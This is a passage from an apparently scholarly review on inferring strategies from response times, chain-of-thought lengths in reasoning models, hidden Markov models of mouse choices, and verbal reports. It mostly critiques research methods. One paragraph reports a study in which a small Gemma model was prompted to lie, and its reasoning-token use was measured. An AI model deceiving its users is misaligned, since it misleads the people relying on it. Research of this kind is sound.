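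Response times can also form two humps when a person uses only one strategy. With few data and little smoothing, the second hump may be due to chance. Even a real one may come from differences between the problems. For example, someone who always uses take-the-best and needs a second to look up each cue will take about one second on problems that the first cue decides and about four seconds on problems that only the fourth cue decides. Their times on a mix of these problems will form two humps.

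This person could also pass the fixed-point test. Suppose the first cue decides 20% of the problems in one condition, 50% in the next and 80% in the last, and the fourth cue decides the rest. The response times are then a mixture of the same two distributions in different proportions, so all three curves cross at the same response time. The theorem applies whether the two distributions come from two strategies or from two kinds of problem. An investigator can rule out this explanation by using the same problems in every condition.

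## Treating the length of a chain of thought as a response time

The number of seconds a language model takes to answer depends on the computers it runs on, so it reveals little about the problem. Researchers instead count tokens, the fragments of text a model writes one at a time. The model runs once for each token, so a chain of thought twice as long takes roughly twice as much computation.

A 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues made this comparison prominent. MIT News summed it up as showing a similar "cost of thinking" in people and reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought correlated with human response times at .57 on average within a task. The correlation across tasks was .97, but that figure compares the averages of only seven tasks.

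### What else makes a text long

People have a reason to stop thinking about a problem, because they could spend the time on something else. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which is like setting γ, the penalty for time in the formula for rational metareasoning, to zero. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under such a reward no model that stops after a finite average number of steps is optimal, because another attempt can only help. The proof assumes that further steps never undo progress, but a real model can abandon a correct answer as it continues reasoning.

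They also cut short correct chains of thought from four models and made each model answer at once, to measure how much of the text it needed. On average, they could remove 61% to 93% of the steps without changing the answer. In six of the eight pairings of a model with a mathematics test, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. The length of a chain of thought can therefore far exceed what the answer requires. The first step didn't necessarily contain the solution, because the models may have been able to solve many of these problems without writing any steps.

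Models also differ in how much they write for the same task. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave 53 models simple tasks such as sorting and adding numbers. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote 379 tokens on average and got 79% right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason, wrote 6,781 tokens and got 70% right. When Srivastava and colleagues limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell from 72% to 44%.

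### Harder problems usually get longer text

The best-supported claim is that models write more on problems that take people longer. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the lengths of the chains of thought, and has to rule out that harder problems are just longer to read.

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) set the difficulty in advance. 1,854 people each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that more likely broke a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. If only one post contains a racist slur, that cue alone can decide the choice, as in take-the-best. If both contain the same slur, the reader has to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer on pairs whose posts used the same kind of language, and the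 models wrote 51% to 306% more.

For single decisions, the correlation between human time and model length was .15 to .19. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of language, it rose to between .85 and .93. Averaging can raise a correlation this much by reducing noise. Suppose the combination accounts for 5% of the variance in human times and 60% of the variance in model lengths, with the same pattern in both, and everything else is unrelated noise. The correlation is then √(.05 × .60) ≈ .17 for single decisions, but .99 for averages of about 1,000 decisions. We can therefore learn from the high correlations which kinds of pair take longer, but very little about how long a particular person or model will take on a particular pair.

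*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compares people's response times with the lengths of models' chains of thought on 160 problems that ask for the best explanation. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Each of 120 people answered 40 problems. Longer problems took people longer (r = .67), so Arthur removed from both measures the variation that prompt length predicted, then correlated what was left. The correlations ranged from .23 to .55 across seven reasoning models.

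The correlation was also .20 for DeepSeek-V3, which Arthur included as a model without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, reached .33, but the difference was not statistically significant, so part of the correlation may come from ordinary text generation. Averaging 25 runs per problem raised the correlation for gpt-oss-20b from .41 to .55, but Arthur also made the model's choice of words more random in those runs, so averaging may not explain the whole increase.

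Hu and Wang tested finer differences in arithmetic by comparing easier and harder versions of problems, such as sums with and without carrying, in two models at three levels of reasoning effort. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The effort setting hardly changed the lengths in arithmetic, so this is closer to 16 comparisons, each made three times. Some of the harder versions also have more digits or more numbers to copy out. Carrying is a better test because it doesn't lengthen the problem, but its effect was significant only for the larger model, on sums written in numerals.

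A correlation between length and difficulty can also come from imitation. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had solved it. The number of operations A* needs measures difficulty exactly. On new mazes of the same type, the model solved 80% and wrote more when A* needed more operations. On mazes built in a different style, this relationship disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, which are trivial, the model found a valid path in only five, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

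Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it needs. This may not carry over to large reasoning models, because their model learned only by copying records, with no reward for correct answers. It may also have produced long texts on open grids just because it failed to stop. Still, a researcher who had tested it only on familiar mazes would have thought that length tracked the computation needed. Davidson's invented posts offer some protection against this mistake, since the models can't have memorised how long to deliberate over those particular pairs.

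### Whether a longer attempt contains more reasoning

Even if models write longer texts for harder problems, a longer attempt at the same problem doesn't necessarily involve more reasoning than a shorter one. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues. On puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids, the lengths of five models' texts correlated with the time people took at .16 to .30 across puzzles. But within the same puzzle, people who solved it took about 27% longer than those who failed, whereas models wrote longer texts in their failed attempts than in their successful ones.

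Some people seem to fail because they give up early, while others work hard without success. The quickest quarter of their failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter a median of 79. The failed model texts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "hmm", than successful texts of similar length.

However, the data contain only one scored response per model for each puzzle. Wang could compare a model that failed a puzzle with another that solved it, but not two attempts at the same puzzle by the same model. Successes were rare, and QwQ-32B failed on 380 of the 400 puzzles. On a test of relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed people and models separately on this test, successful attempts were longer for both.

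Zhai and colleagues drew three responses from each model on 150 competition problems and sorted each model's responses into ten groups by length.

| Model | Correct in the shortest tenth | Correct in the best tenth | Correct in the longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 91% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 84% |

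They think unusual length is a sign of struggle in the first two models and mostly a matter of style in the other two. If they're right, researchers can't assume that length means the same thing in different models. But each tenth mixes different problems, and the hardest ones presumably fill the longest tenth. A model could show the same drop even if its longer attempts at any given problem were just as good as its shorter ones. A limit of 8,192 tokens may also have cut off some long attempts before they reached an answer. The limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer in nearly all the models it examined, even well below the limit.

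*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) uses a better design. It samples several responses to each question, ranks them by length and compares accuracy at each rank. Every question contributes one response to each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Any remaining link between length and accuracy is still a correlation, because a model may write more when it has already gone wrong.

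To find out what extra text does, researchers have to vary the length of the chain of thought. Wang proposes randomly assigning runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets, and asking for an answer in the same way when each budget runs out. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation helps on average, even if many long attempts fail.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did something close to this by giving four reasoning models 30 decision problems, each with and without an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. None of the models became reliably less sensitive to these features as it wrote more, although some varied little in how much they wrote.

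Token counts don't measure reasoning directly either, because a model can do different amounts of processing per token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a measure of effort based on predictions read from a network's intermediate layers, and reports that it tracks accuracy more reliably than token counts do. Claiming that a longer attempt involved more reasoning would require evidence of this kind as well as the token count.

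### When lengths fall into two clusters

If a model sometimes recalls an answer and sometimes works it out, its texts might be short on some runs and long on others. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 solutions to each of 20 problems from three models. For two of the models, a gamma distribution, which here had one peak and a long tail, described the lengths well. The lengths for the third, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had two peaks. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes such behaviour to a model alternating between memorised solutions and genuine reasoning. They say that describing it would require a mixture model, but they didn't fit one.

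Two peaks alone are weak evidence for that explanation. Wachi and colleagues stopped every solution at 1,024 tokens, which can create a peak at that length if many solutions reach it. A model might also use the same method every time but sometimes repeat the work to check the result, which would add a peak at about twice the length.

When researchers pool many prompts, differences in length may come more from the prompts than from the procedure. *ServeGen* (2025) found two peaks in the ratio of reasoning length to answer length in real requests to DeepSeek-R1. It attributes them to two kinds of task, one calling for a fuller answer and the other for a more concise one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found peaks in reasoning length near 1,000 and 3,000 tokens even for simple sentences that served as controls for confusing ones. Some of these chains of thought kept returning to the same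 point of grammar, so the long ones may reflect repetition.

To claim that there are two modes, researchers need repeated runs on the same problem, a length limit that the texts rarely reach, and some difference between the clusters besides length. The altered bat-and-ball puzzle, with a total of $1.30, could reveal such a difference. If the short texts come from recall, they should give the famous answer of 5 cents much more often than the long ones do. If both clusters are equally accurate on altered puzzles, recall of the old answer is a poor explanation for the short texts.

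Some developers have built the two modes into their models. *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to choose between quick and slow responses to questions about images. Its quick responses are generally under 50 tokens, while the length of its slow ones varies with the task.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that some ordinary reasoning models also have two modes. When the researchers made a model begin its reasoning with the word "To", the smaller version used 5.4 times fewer tokens and the larger one 3.3 times fewer. On demanding tasks, the shorter responses kept 60% and 68% of the original accuracy, respectively. This is stronger evidence than a pair of peaks, because the researchers changed the opening and the rest of the text changed with it. But a model that used the same procedure and stopped sooner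 would also write less and make more mistakes.

### What a fixed-point test on lengths would require

The fixed-point test could in principle show whether the lengths in several conditions come from different proportions of the same two modes. A researcher would run one model many times on each of many problems in every condition, treating each problem as the original test treats a person. Because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times without tiring or learning, the researcher could estimate the distributions of lengths far better than psychologists can usually estimate those of response times.

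The runs have to involve some randomness. Hu and Wang made their models always pick the most probable next token, which gives one length per problem and no distribution to analyse. The long tail of very long texts is easy to handle by taking logarithms of the lengths. This rescales both densities by the same factor at any given length, so two curves that cross at 500 tokens still cross there.

The conditions must change how often the model uses each mode without changing the lengths each mode produces. Using a token budget to create three conditions can work badly, as Kraishan's records show. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

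| Budget for reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 tokens | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 tokens | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 tokens | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens at all three positive budgets, because the service converted each budget into a general level of effort. If the curves lie on top of each other, the test can favour a fixed point without good reason. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79% of its runs. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its budget and wrote noticeably more when the budget was larger. But its average token counts can't show whether it used a longer mode more often or wrote more in every mode.

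The second possibility would make the test invalid. *From Long to Short* (2025) limited the number of steps a Llama model could take on mathematics problems, and found that the whole distribution of lengths shifted toward longer texts as the limit was loosened. This would happen if the model adjusted every text to the limit, although a change in proportions could also contribute.

Suppose a model has a short mode with a median of 200 tokens and a long mode with a median of 1,000. In both modes, the natural logarithm of the length is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two density curves cross at √(200 × 1,000) ≈ 447 tokens, and every mixture of them passes through the same point. Now suppose the model uses the long mode on 80% of runs under a loose budget, 50% under a medium one and 20% under a tight one. If the medium and tight budgets also shorten the long texts,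 to medians of 800 and 600 tokens, the three pairs of curves cross near 445, 497 and 576 tokens. With enough data, the test would reject a fixed point even though the model used two modes in every condition.

A better experiment would leave the budget alone and vary something that affects the choice of method, such as whether the prompt includes a similar puzzle with its solution. That could also change the model's writing style. To check, the researcher could sort the texts by the method they appear to use and see whether the lengths for each method stay the same across conditions. Researchers can't do this with people's response times alone, but the check depends on whether the text states the real steps.

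No published study appears to have run the fixed-point test on lengths or fitted a mixture of two distributions to them. The closest study is *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which a small Gemma model had to answer truthfully, lie or talk "bullshit". The model sometimes wrote no reasoning at all, so the study analysed whether it reasoned separately from how long its reasoning was. The model was least likely to reason when telling the truth, and when it did reason, it used about 10% fewer tokens than when lying. An average over all the replies would have combined these two effects. This method works because it is easy to see whether a reply contains reasoning, but it can't separate two modes that both produce reasoning text.

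## Telling sudden switches from gradual change

A distribution of response times or text lengths leaves out the order of the responses. But people and animals may respond one way for a while before changing to another, and in that case the order shows roughly when they changed. The order can also help show whether the change was sudden or gradual, though this is harder than it sounds.

### Hidden Markov models

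In a hidden Markov model, behaviour depends on a latent state, an unobserved condition that usually lasts for a while. Each state has a response rule, which gives the probability of each response. A transition table gives the probabilities of staying in the current state or moving to another before the next trial.

Suppose a mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and earns water by choosing that side. The mouse is either engaged or biased towards the left. The numbers in this example are invented.

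| | Engaged | Biased |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses left when the pattern is on the left | 90% | 80% |
| Chooses left when the pattern is on the right | 10% | 80% |
| Stays in the same state for the next trial | 98% | 98% |

At first there is only a 5% chance that the mouse is biased. Then the pattern appears on the right three times in a row, and the mouse chooses left each time. Each of these errors is eight times as likely in the biased state, so after the first one the probability of that state is

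(.05 × .80) / (.05 × .80 + .95 × .10) ≈ .30

The probability is .78 after the second error and .96 after the third. If the mouse had instead chosen correctly on the second trial, the probability would have fallen back to .09, and the first error would have looked like a slip.

Later trials also change how we interpret earlier ones. Once we know about all three errors, the probability that the mouse was already biased at the first one rises from .30 to .92.

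In practice the investigator doesn't know the probabilities in the table either. A computer starts by guessing them, infers the states, re-estimates the probabilities from those states, and repeats the last two steps until the probabilities barely change. The investigator fits models with one state, two states, three states and so on, and can compare how well they predict trials left out of the fitting.

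If every row of the transition table is the same, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. The model is then an ordinary mixture that draws a strategy independently for each response, so the order of the trials doesn't help identify which strategy was used.

### Discrete states in mice

In 2022, researchers in Jonathan Pillow's laboratory at Princeton and their collaborators fitted hidden Markov models to the choices of mice judging visual stimuli. Each state had its own response rule, which converted a weighted sum of the stimulus strength, a general preference for one side, the previous choice and whether that choice had earned a reward into a probability of choosing the right-hand side.

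The researchers used three states for 37 mice: an engaged state, in which the stimulus largely determined the choice, and two biased states, one for each side. For 15 mice in another experiment, they added a fourth state, in which the mice tended to repeat choices that had just been rewarded. The states lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often switched several times in a session. The researchers found interleaved strategies in human data too.

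The usual explanation for errors on easy trials had been lapses, brief failures that occur at random. Random lapses shouldn't produce many long runs of the same choice. In about 180,000 trials, the 37 mice made 6,111 runs of more than five identical choices. The researchers simulated the experiment 100 times with each of two lapse models, and none of those simulations produced that many runs. With the three-state model, 15 of 100 simulations did. So the three-state model explains the runs better than the lapse models do, although it still usually produced too few.

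The model also makes a prediction about how long states last. If the probability of staying is *a*, a state lasts exactly *t* trials with probability

(1 − a) × a^(t−1)

When *a* is .98, a state lasts 50 trials on average, but the most common duration is one trial. In the mouse that the researchers examined, the durations of the biased states roughly followed the formula, but those of the engaged state did not, because it sometimes lasted a whole session of 90 trials.

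### Weights that drift

The same laboratory had already helped to build a model without any states. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, introduced PsyTrack, which also predicts choices from a weighted sum but lets every weight change a little on each trial:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + noise

The noise has a standard deviation σ, which PsyTrack estimates from the choices. A weight with a large σ drifts quickly, and weights can change by a different amount between sessions than between trials. Roy and colleagues applied the method to mice, rats and people learning a task, and found large differences in how individual mice learned. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* adds a direction to the drift by modeling the weights of 31 mice as following a learning rule that increases reward, plus noise.

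Either kind of model can fit data that the other kind produced. Suppose a mouse's weight on the stimulus drops from 3 to 0 between one trial and the next. A drifting weight typically moves σ × √n in *n* trials, so a change of 3 takes about 900 trials if σ is 0.1 and about 36 if σ is 0.5. PsyTrack can follow the drop if σ is large, but a large σ also implies that the weight wanders just as far while the mouse is in a stable state. The estimate of σ will be a compromise, so the sudden drop will look gradual.

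Now suppose the weight declines steadily from 4 to 0 over 800 trials. A hidden Markov model with four states can approximate this decline with values of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for 200 trials each, which are never off by more than 0.5. For a stimulus of strength 1, and with no other influences, the largest error in the predicted choices is at the end, when the model predicts 62% correct and the mouse's true rate is 50%. A few dozen choices would barely reveal this error, so the investigator would report three switches even though the change was gradual.

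One difference from real switching is that each state in this example occurs once, in order. An animal that really switches can return to the same few states and go from the highest weight to the lowest without passing through the weights in between.

Pillow's group compared the two models on choices they had held back. The model with states predicted these better for all 37 mice, and for all 15 in the other experiment. The result is unusually clear, and there is no obvious favouritism because Pillow worked on both models. But PsyTrack assumes that change happens in many small steps, and sudden changes violate that assumption. A model whose weights drift and occasionally jump would be harder to beat.

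### Evidence from outside the model

*Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted two kinds of hidden Markov model to data from rats, one with a weighted sum as its response rule and one with evidence accumulation. The two models produced similar states in every rat. But both assume discrete states, so their agreement can't show that the states are discrete. In the two rats examined closely, the three states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus influenced the choice, and cutting a continuous scale into three parts would also produce that difference.

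Some findings fit a continuous scale better than a set of distinct states. According to *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes*, both species fluctuate between relying on the stimulus and relying on their own recent perceptual choices, with one influence rising as the other falls. The fluctuations follow a 1/f pattern, meaning slow ones are larger than fast ones and no single duration is typical, whereas a hidden Markov model with a few states has typical durations.

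If a state is a real condition of the animal, it should be related to something other than the choices used to infer it. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* found such a relation in mice that ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites earlier work in which mice relied on distinct neural circuits in different states. These results make it hard to dismiss the states as a statistical artefact. It is less clear whether the states are discrete, since arousal can vary by degrees. They also may not all be strategies. A mouse that keeps choosing left may be following the rule "choose left whatever you see", which is a strategy in the sense used here, or it may have stopped paying attention.

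### Strategy switches in people

A single choice between left and right reveals so little that an investigator needs a run of trials to infer a state. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, get much more information from each trial. Their participants move a spider along one of six three-step paths. Every location hides a gain or loss of up to $48, and participants can pay $1 per location to reveal the amounts before they move. The largest sums tend to be at the ends of the paths, so it helps to look there first.

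The method compares a person's clicks with 79 planning strategies and infers which one they most likely used on each trial. It also allows for trials where the person used an unknown strategy or none. It inferred strategies accurately on simulated data.

One participant looked at two immediate outcomes on the first trial and at three final outcomes on the last. Jain and colleagues describe this as the gradual discovery of a more far-sighted strategy. But their method assigns each trial one strategy from a list, so even a gradual change has to appear as a series of switches. The list has 79 strategies, so the steps can be small. If it contained only "short-sighted" and "far-sighted", the same clicks would look like a single jump.

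### States in the activations of language models

With a language model, researchers can look for states in the activations instead of the answers. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version further trained in reasoning. The models worked mostly on mathematics problems. Their method has five steps.

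1. Let the model write a chain of thought and split it into sentences.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each sentence, in one layer of the network.
3. Compress these thousands of numbers into a few coordinates. A small network called CEBRA does this, trained to put neighbouring sentences of a text close together and other sentences far apart.
4. Fit a switching model. It has a transition table like the one for the mouse, but each state has a linear equation in place of a response rule. The equation predicts the coordinates of the next sentence from those of the current one.
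5. Assign each sentence to its most probable state.

The equation for state *s* is

zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ × zₜ + bₛ + noise

where *z* stands for the coordinates and *A* and *b* for numbers estimated separately for each state.

To choose the number of states, Harrasse and colleagues minimised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × ln(number of observations)

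If the compressed points had three coordinates, going from four states to five would add 26 parameters. With 1,000 observations, the BIC penalty would rise by about 180, so the fifth state would have to raise the log-likelihood by at least 90. The penalty grows slowly with the amount of text, while small improvements in fit add up over every sentence. Reasoning models usually write more, so BIC might favor more states for them even if their activations moved in the same way.

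### What changed with reasoning training

This table gives averages over the four sets of problems, first for the base model and then for the reasoning model. Persistence is the share of sentences that stay in the same state as the sentence before. The effective number of states gives less weight to rarely used states. Differentiation measures how far the transition table is from making every next state equally likely.

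| Model pair | Persistence | Effective number of states | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | .70 → .82 | 4.60 → 4.65 | .48 → .60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | .78 → .79 | 2.60 → 5.30 | .39 → .61 |
| Qwen-14B | .78 → .77 | 3.00 → 5.80 | .43 → .58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | .74 → .79 | 5.25 → 5.59 | .55 → .60 |

In the Llama pair, a persistence of .70 means a state lasts 3.3 sentences on average, and .82 means 5.6. Persistence hardly changed in two of the Qwen pairs, so the word "persistent" in the paper's title fits some models better than others. When Harrasse and colleagues themselves trained a Llama model on reasoning texts, its persistence fell. They suggest that longer or fuller training might be needed.

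They consider the rise in differentiation the most consistent result, because it appears in all four pairs. But differentiation adds almost nothing to the other two columns, persistence and number of states. If remaining in the same state is the only transition more likely than chance, differentiation equals persistence minus 1/n, where n is the number of states. This formula gives exactly the table's values for the Llama pair, .48 and .60, and comes within .02 for the other pairs. So these figures show that the reasoning models had more states, longer-lasting states or both, but not that the states follow each other in a more definite order.

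Reasoning models also get more answers right, which could have produced the difference. Harrasse and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models on arithmetic word problems that both had solved, this time using five states for every model. Persistence rose from .71 to .90 for Qwen-14B and from .56 to .69 for Qwen-1.5B.

That looks much stronger than the table, but the fixed number of states may be partly responsible. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many states can split one real state into copies, which leaves the fit unchanged and lowers the measured persistence. BIC had selected about three states for these two base models, so fitting five could have made them appear to switch states more often than they do.

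### Shuffled sentences and swapped states

CEBRA learns to place neighbouring sentences close together, so its training could itself create persistence. When Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on pairs of sentences that were not neighbours, the reasoning models still had higher persistence than the base models in all 12 combinations of model and problem set. But the absolute figures depended on the compression. For Qwen-14B on the word problems, the base model's persistence fell from .74 to .50 and the reasoning model's from .82 to .76.

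They also shuffled the sentences of each text before fitting the states. If the states were only clusters of similar sentences, shuffling shouldn't affect how well they predict the next sentence. The table gives the results for the word problems. The gain is the improvement in R² over a single linear equation.

| | Sentences per state, real order | Sentences per state, shuffled | Gain, real order | Gain, shuffled |
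|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, base | 3.20 | 1.96 | +.075 | −.341 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 7.98 | 3.04 | +.061 | −.349 |
| Llama-8B, base | 6.48 | 4.55 | +.088 | −.165 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 7.82 | 3.05 | +.039 | −.166 |

The states clearly depend on sentence order. But shuffling would also destroy a smooth drift from the problem statement to the answer, so this control can't show that the changes are sudden.

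The gains in the real order are small, and larger for the base models than for the reasoning models. The same is true for the third pair tested on these problems and for all three pairs on a harder mathematics test. If reasoning training made a model switch more distinctly between ways of working, we would expect switching equations to help more with the reasoning models.

In another test, Harrasse and colleagues randomly reassigned the fitted equations among the states. Prediction became much worse, so the equations do differ. The test changed only their statistical model, not the language model, though they call it a causal intervention. Predictions from the four-state account of the steadily declining mouse would also get worse if someone shuffled its weights.

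### Transplanting the dynamics

The transplant does change the language model. While a base model writes, the program reads its activations every 20 tokens and finds the nearest state of the reasoning model. It then nudges the activations toward the state that most often comes next. When persistence is around .8, that is usually the current state, so much of this nudging probably keeps the model doing what it was already doing.

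Harrasse and colleagues tried this on problems that the base model had failed on all eight attempts. Given eight attempts with the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of 50 word problems at least once, and Llama-8B solved 46% of 30. On the other problem sets, the share solved was between 22% and 33%.

They chose these problems because the base model had solved none of them, and then compared the new results with zero. But a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and would then have a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight new attempts, even without the nudges. The right comparisons are a new set of attempts without the nudges and another with random nudges of the same size. Without them, the transplant shows that a nudged model can still solve some of these problems, but not how much the nudges contributed.

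### What it means to beat a single linear model

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) had earlier fitted a similar model to about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in text written by eight language models. A single linear equation predicted the next sentence's activations with an R² of about .51. A model with four states reached about .68 on texts not used for fitting. The paper interprets the states as phases such as breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, or being stuck in a failing loop.

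That is a larger gain than Harrasse and colleagues found, though the two studies compress the activations differently. But a linear equation is easy to outperform, because it can only fit a straight line, and several straight lines fit any smooth curve better than one does.

Suppose the next value is always the square of the current one, and the current values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single rule applies throughout, so there are no states to switch between. If an investigator fits one line to values below 0.5 and another to values above it, the average squared error is one sixteenth of the error from a single line. Selecting by BIC would give two states, and many more with enough data.

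So if a switching model outperforms a single line, the dynamics are not linear. To show that they switch, the model would also have to outperform a smooth curve with about as many parameters, or a model whose equation drifts over the course of the text. It would also help to know whether the activations avoid the region between two states. Carson and Reisizadeh found several clusters in the errors of their linear equation, which is evidence of this kind. But they discarded steps smaller than a certain size, which may have made the movement look more abrupt. Their data also came from many models and tasks, so some clusters may reflect those differences. The texts averaged only about four steps each, too few to tell much about whether a state persists.

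### Strategies or stages

Even if the states are discrete, they may not be strategies. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence of the word-problem solutions by its role, such as planning, computing, checking or giving the final answer. The states partly matched these roles. In Qwen-1.5B, a single state contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Final answers mostly had their own state.

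These look like stages of one procedure. Someone who uses take-the-best on every problem also goes through stages of looking up a cue, comparing the options and announcing a choice. A hidden Markov model fitted to their brain activity might find three states, and an investigator who called each state a strategy would conclude that the person used three strategies instead of one. Checking is not a strategy for the bat-and-ball puzzle, because it doesn't by itself turn the prices into an answer.

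If the states are stages of a solution, that would also explain why they carry over between tasks. Nearly every solution has a beginning, some working and an answer, whatever method the model uses. Harrasse and colleagues trained CEBRA on one set of word problems and used it on others. The transition tables for two sets of word problems and a broad knowledge test had similarity scores of at least .85 out of 1.

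To find strategies this way, a researcher could collect many solutions to the same altered bat-and-ball puzzle and compare their whole sequences of states. Suppose some solutions included a state of setting up an equation while others went straight to an answer, and the direct ones gave 5 cents, the well-known answer to the original puzzle, much more often. The sequences would then distinguish two strategies. A model that always set up the equation, computed and checked would be using one strategy, even if its activations changed sharply between steps.

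## Asking for the strategy: verbal reports and chains of thought

Researchers who sort solutions by method often rely on what people or models say they did. Siegler sorted children's addition times by the strategies the children reported, and the times supported the reports. But people can be sincerely wrong about why they did something, and psychologists have argued for decades about when to believe them.

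### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. If the real cause happens to be a plausible one, the report is correct, but not because the person observed it.

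In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

So something can influence a choice without appearing in the person's explanation. But these people may not have misdescribed what they did. Even if position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the pair on the right, so no individual could tell whether position had decided their own choice. Someone who felt each pair in turn and thought the last one was softest might have reported their thoughts correctly and still left out the cause.

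Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people's reports to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often reports are wrong in general. But they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that it matters what investigators ask for and when. In their model, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory, but new thoughts can displace it within seconds. People who think aloud report this information while they still hold it, but people who explain themselves later may need to reconstruct it.

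Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report:

1. People say thoughts that are already in words, such as the intermediate results in mental arithmetic.
2. People put something into words that they hold in another form, such as an image.
3. People select, explain or infer something that they would not otherwise have attended to, such as the reason for each move.

Their model predicts that the first two levels leave the course of thinking unchanged, although the second may slow it down. The third can change how people solve the problem.

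A 1973 experiment by Karpf supports the first part of this prediction. People saw pairs of letters that differed in features such as size and colour, and had to discover which feature made a letter correct. For 15 problems, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50% longer. Investigators therefore can't treat the response times of people thinking aloud as normal.

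In Gagné and Smith's 1962 experiment on the third level, people moved disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and some had to state a reason for every move. Those who gave reasons needed fewer moves than the others and later did much better on a harder version. This means their reports describe a more deliberate way of solving the puzzle than they would otherwise have used.

Karpf's result shows that talking did little harm, but it doesn't show that what people said was true. As evidence that such reports can be accurate, Ericsson and Simon cite studies that compare them with behaviour. In one similar task, the rules people said they had followed accounted for more than 90% of their responses. These were simple rules, such as choosing the larger letter, and a complicated way of weighing cues may be harder to put into words. Some later studies found that thinking aloud hinders performance,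 so it is safest to include a group that works silently.

### What each side can explain

Ericsson and Simon argue that in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers questioned people too late, asked them to generalise over many trials, or asked for comparisons they had never made. A shopper who sees one arrangement of stockings has no memory of what they would have chosen in another. The point about comparisons is a good reply to the stockings experiment, but delay can't explain the result there because the interviewers asked straight after the choice.

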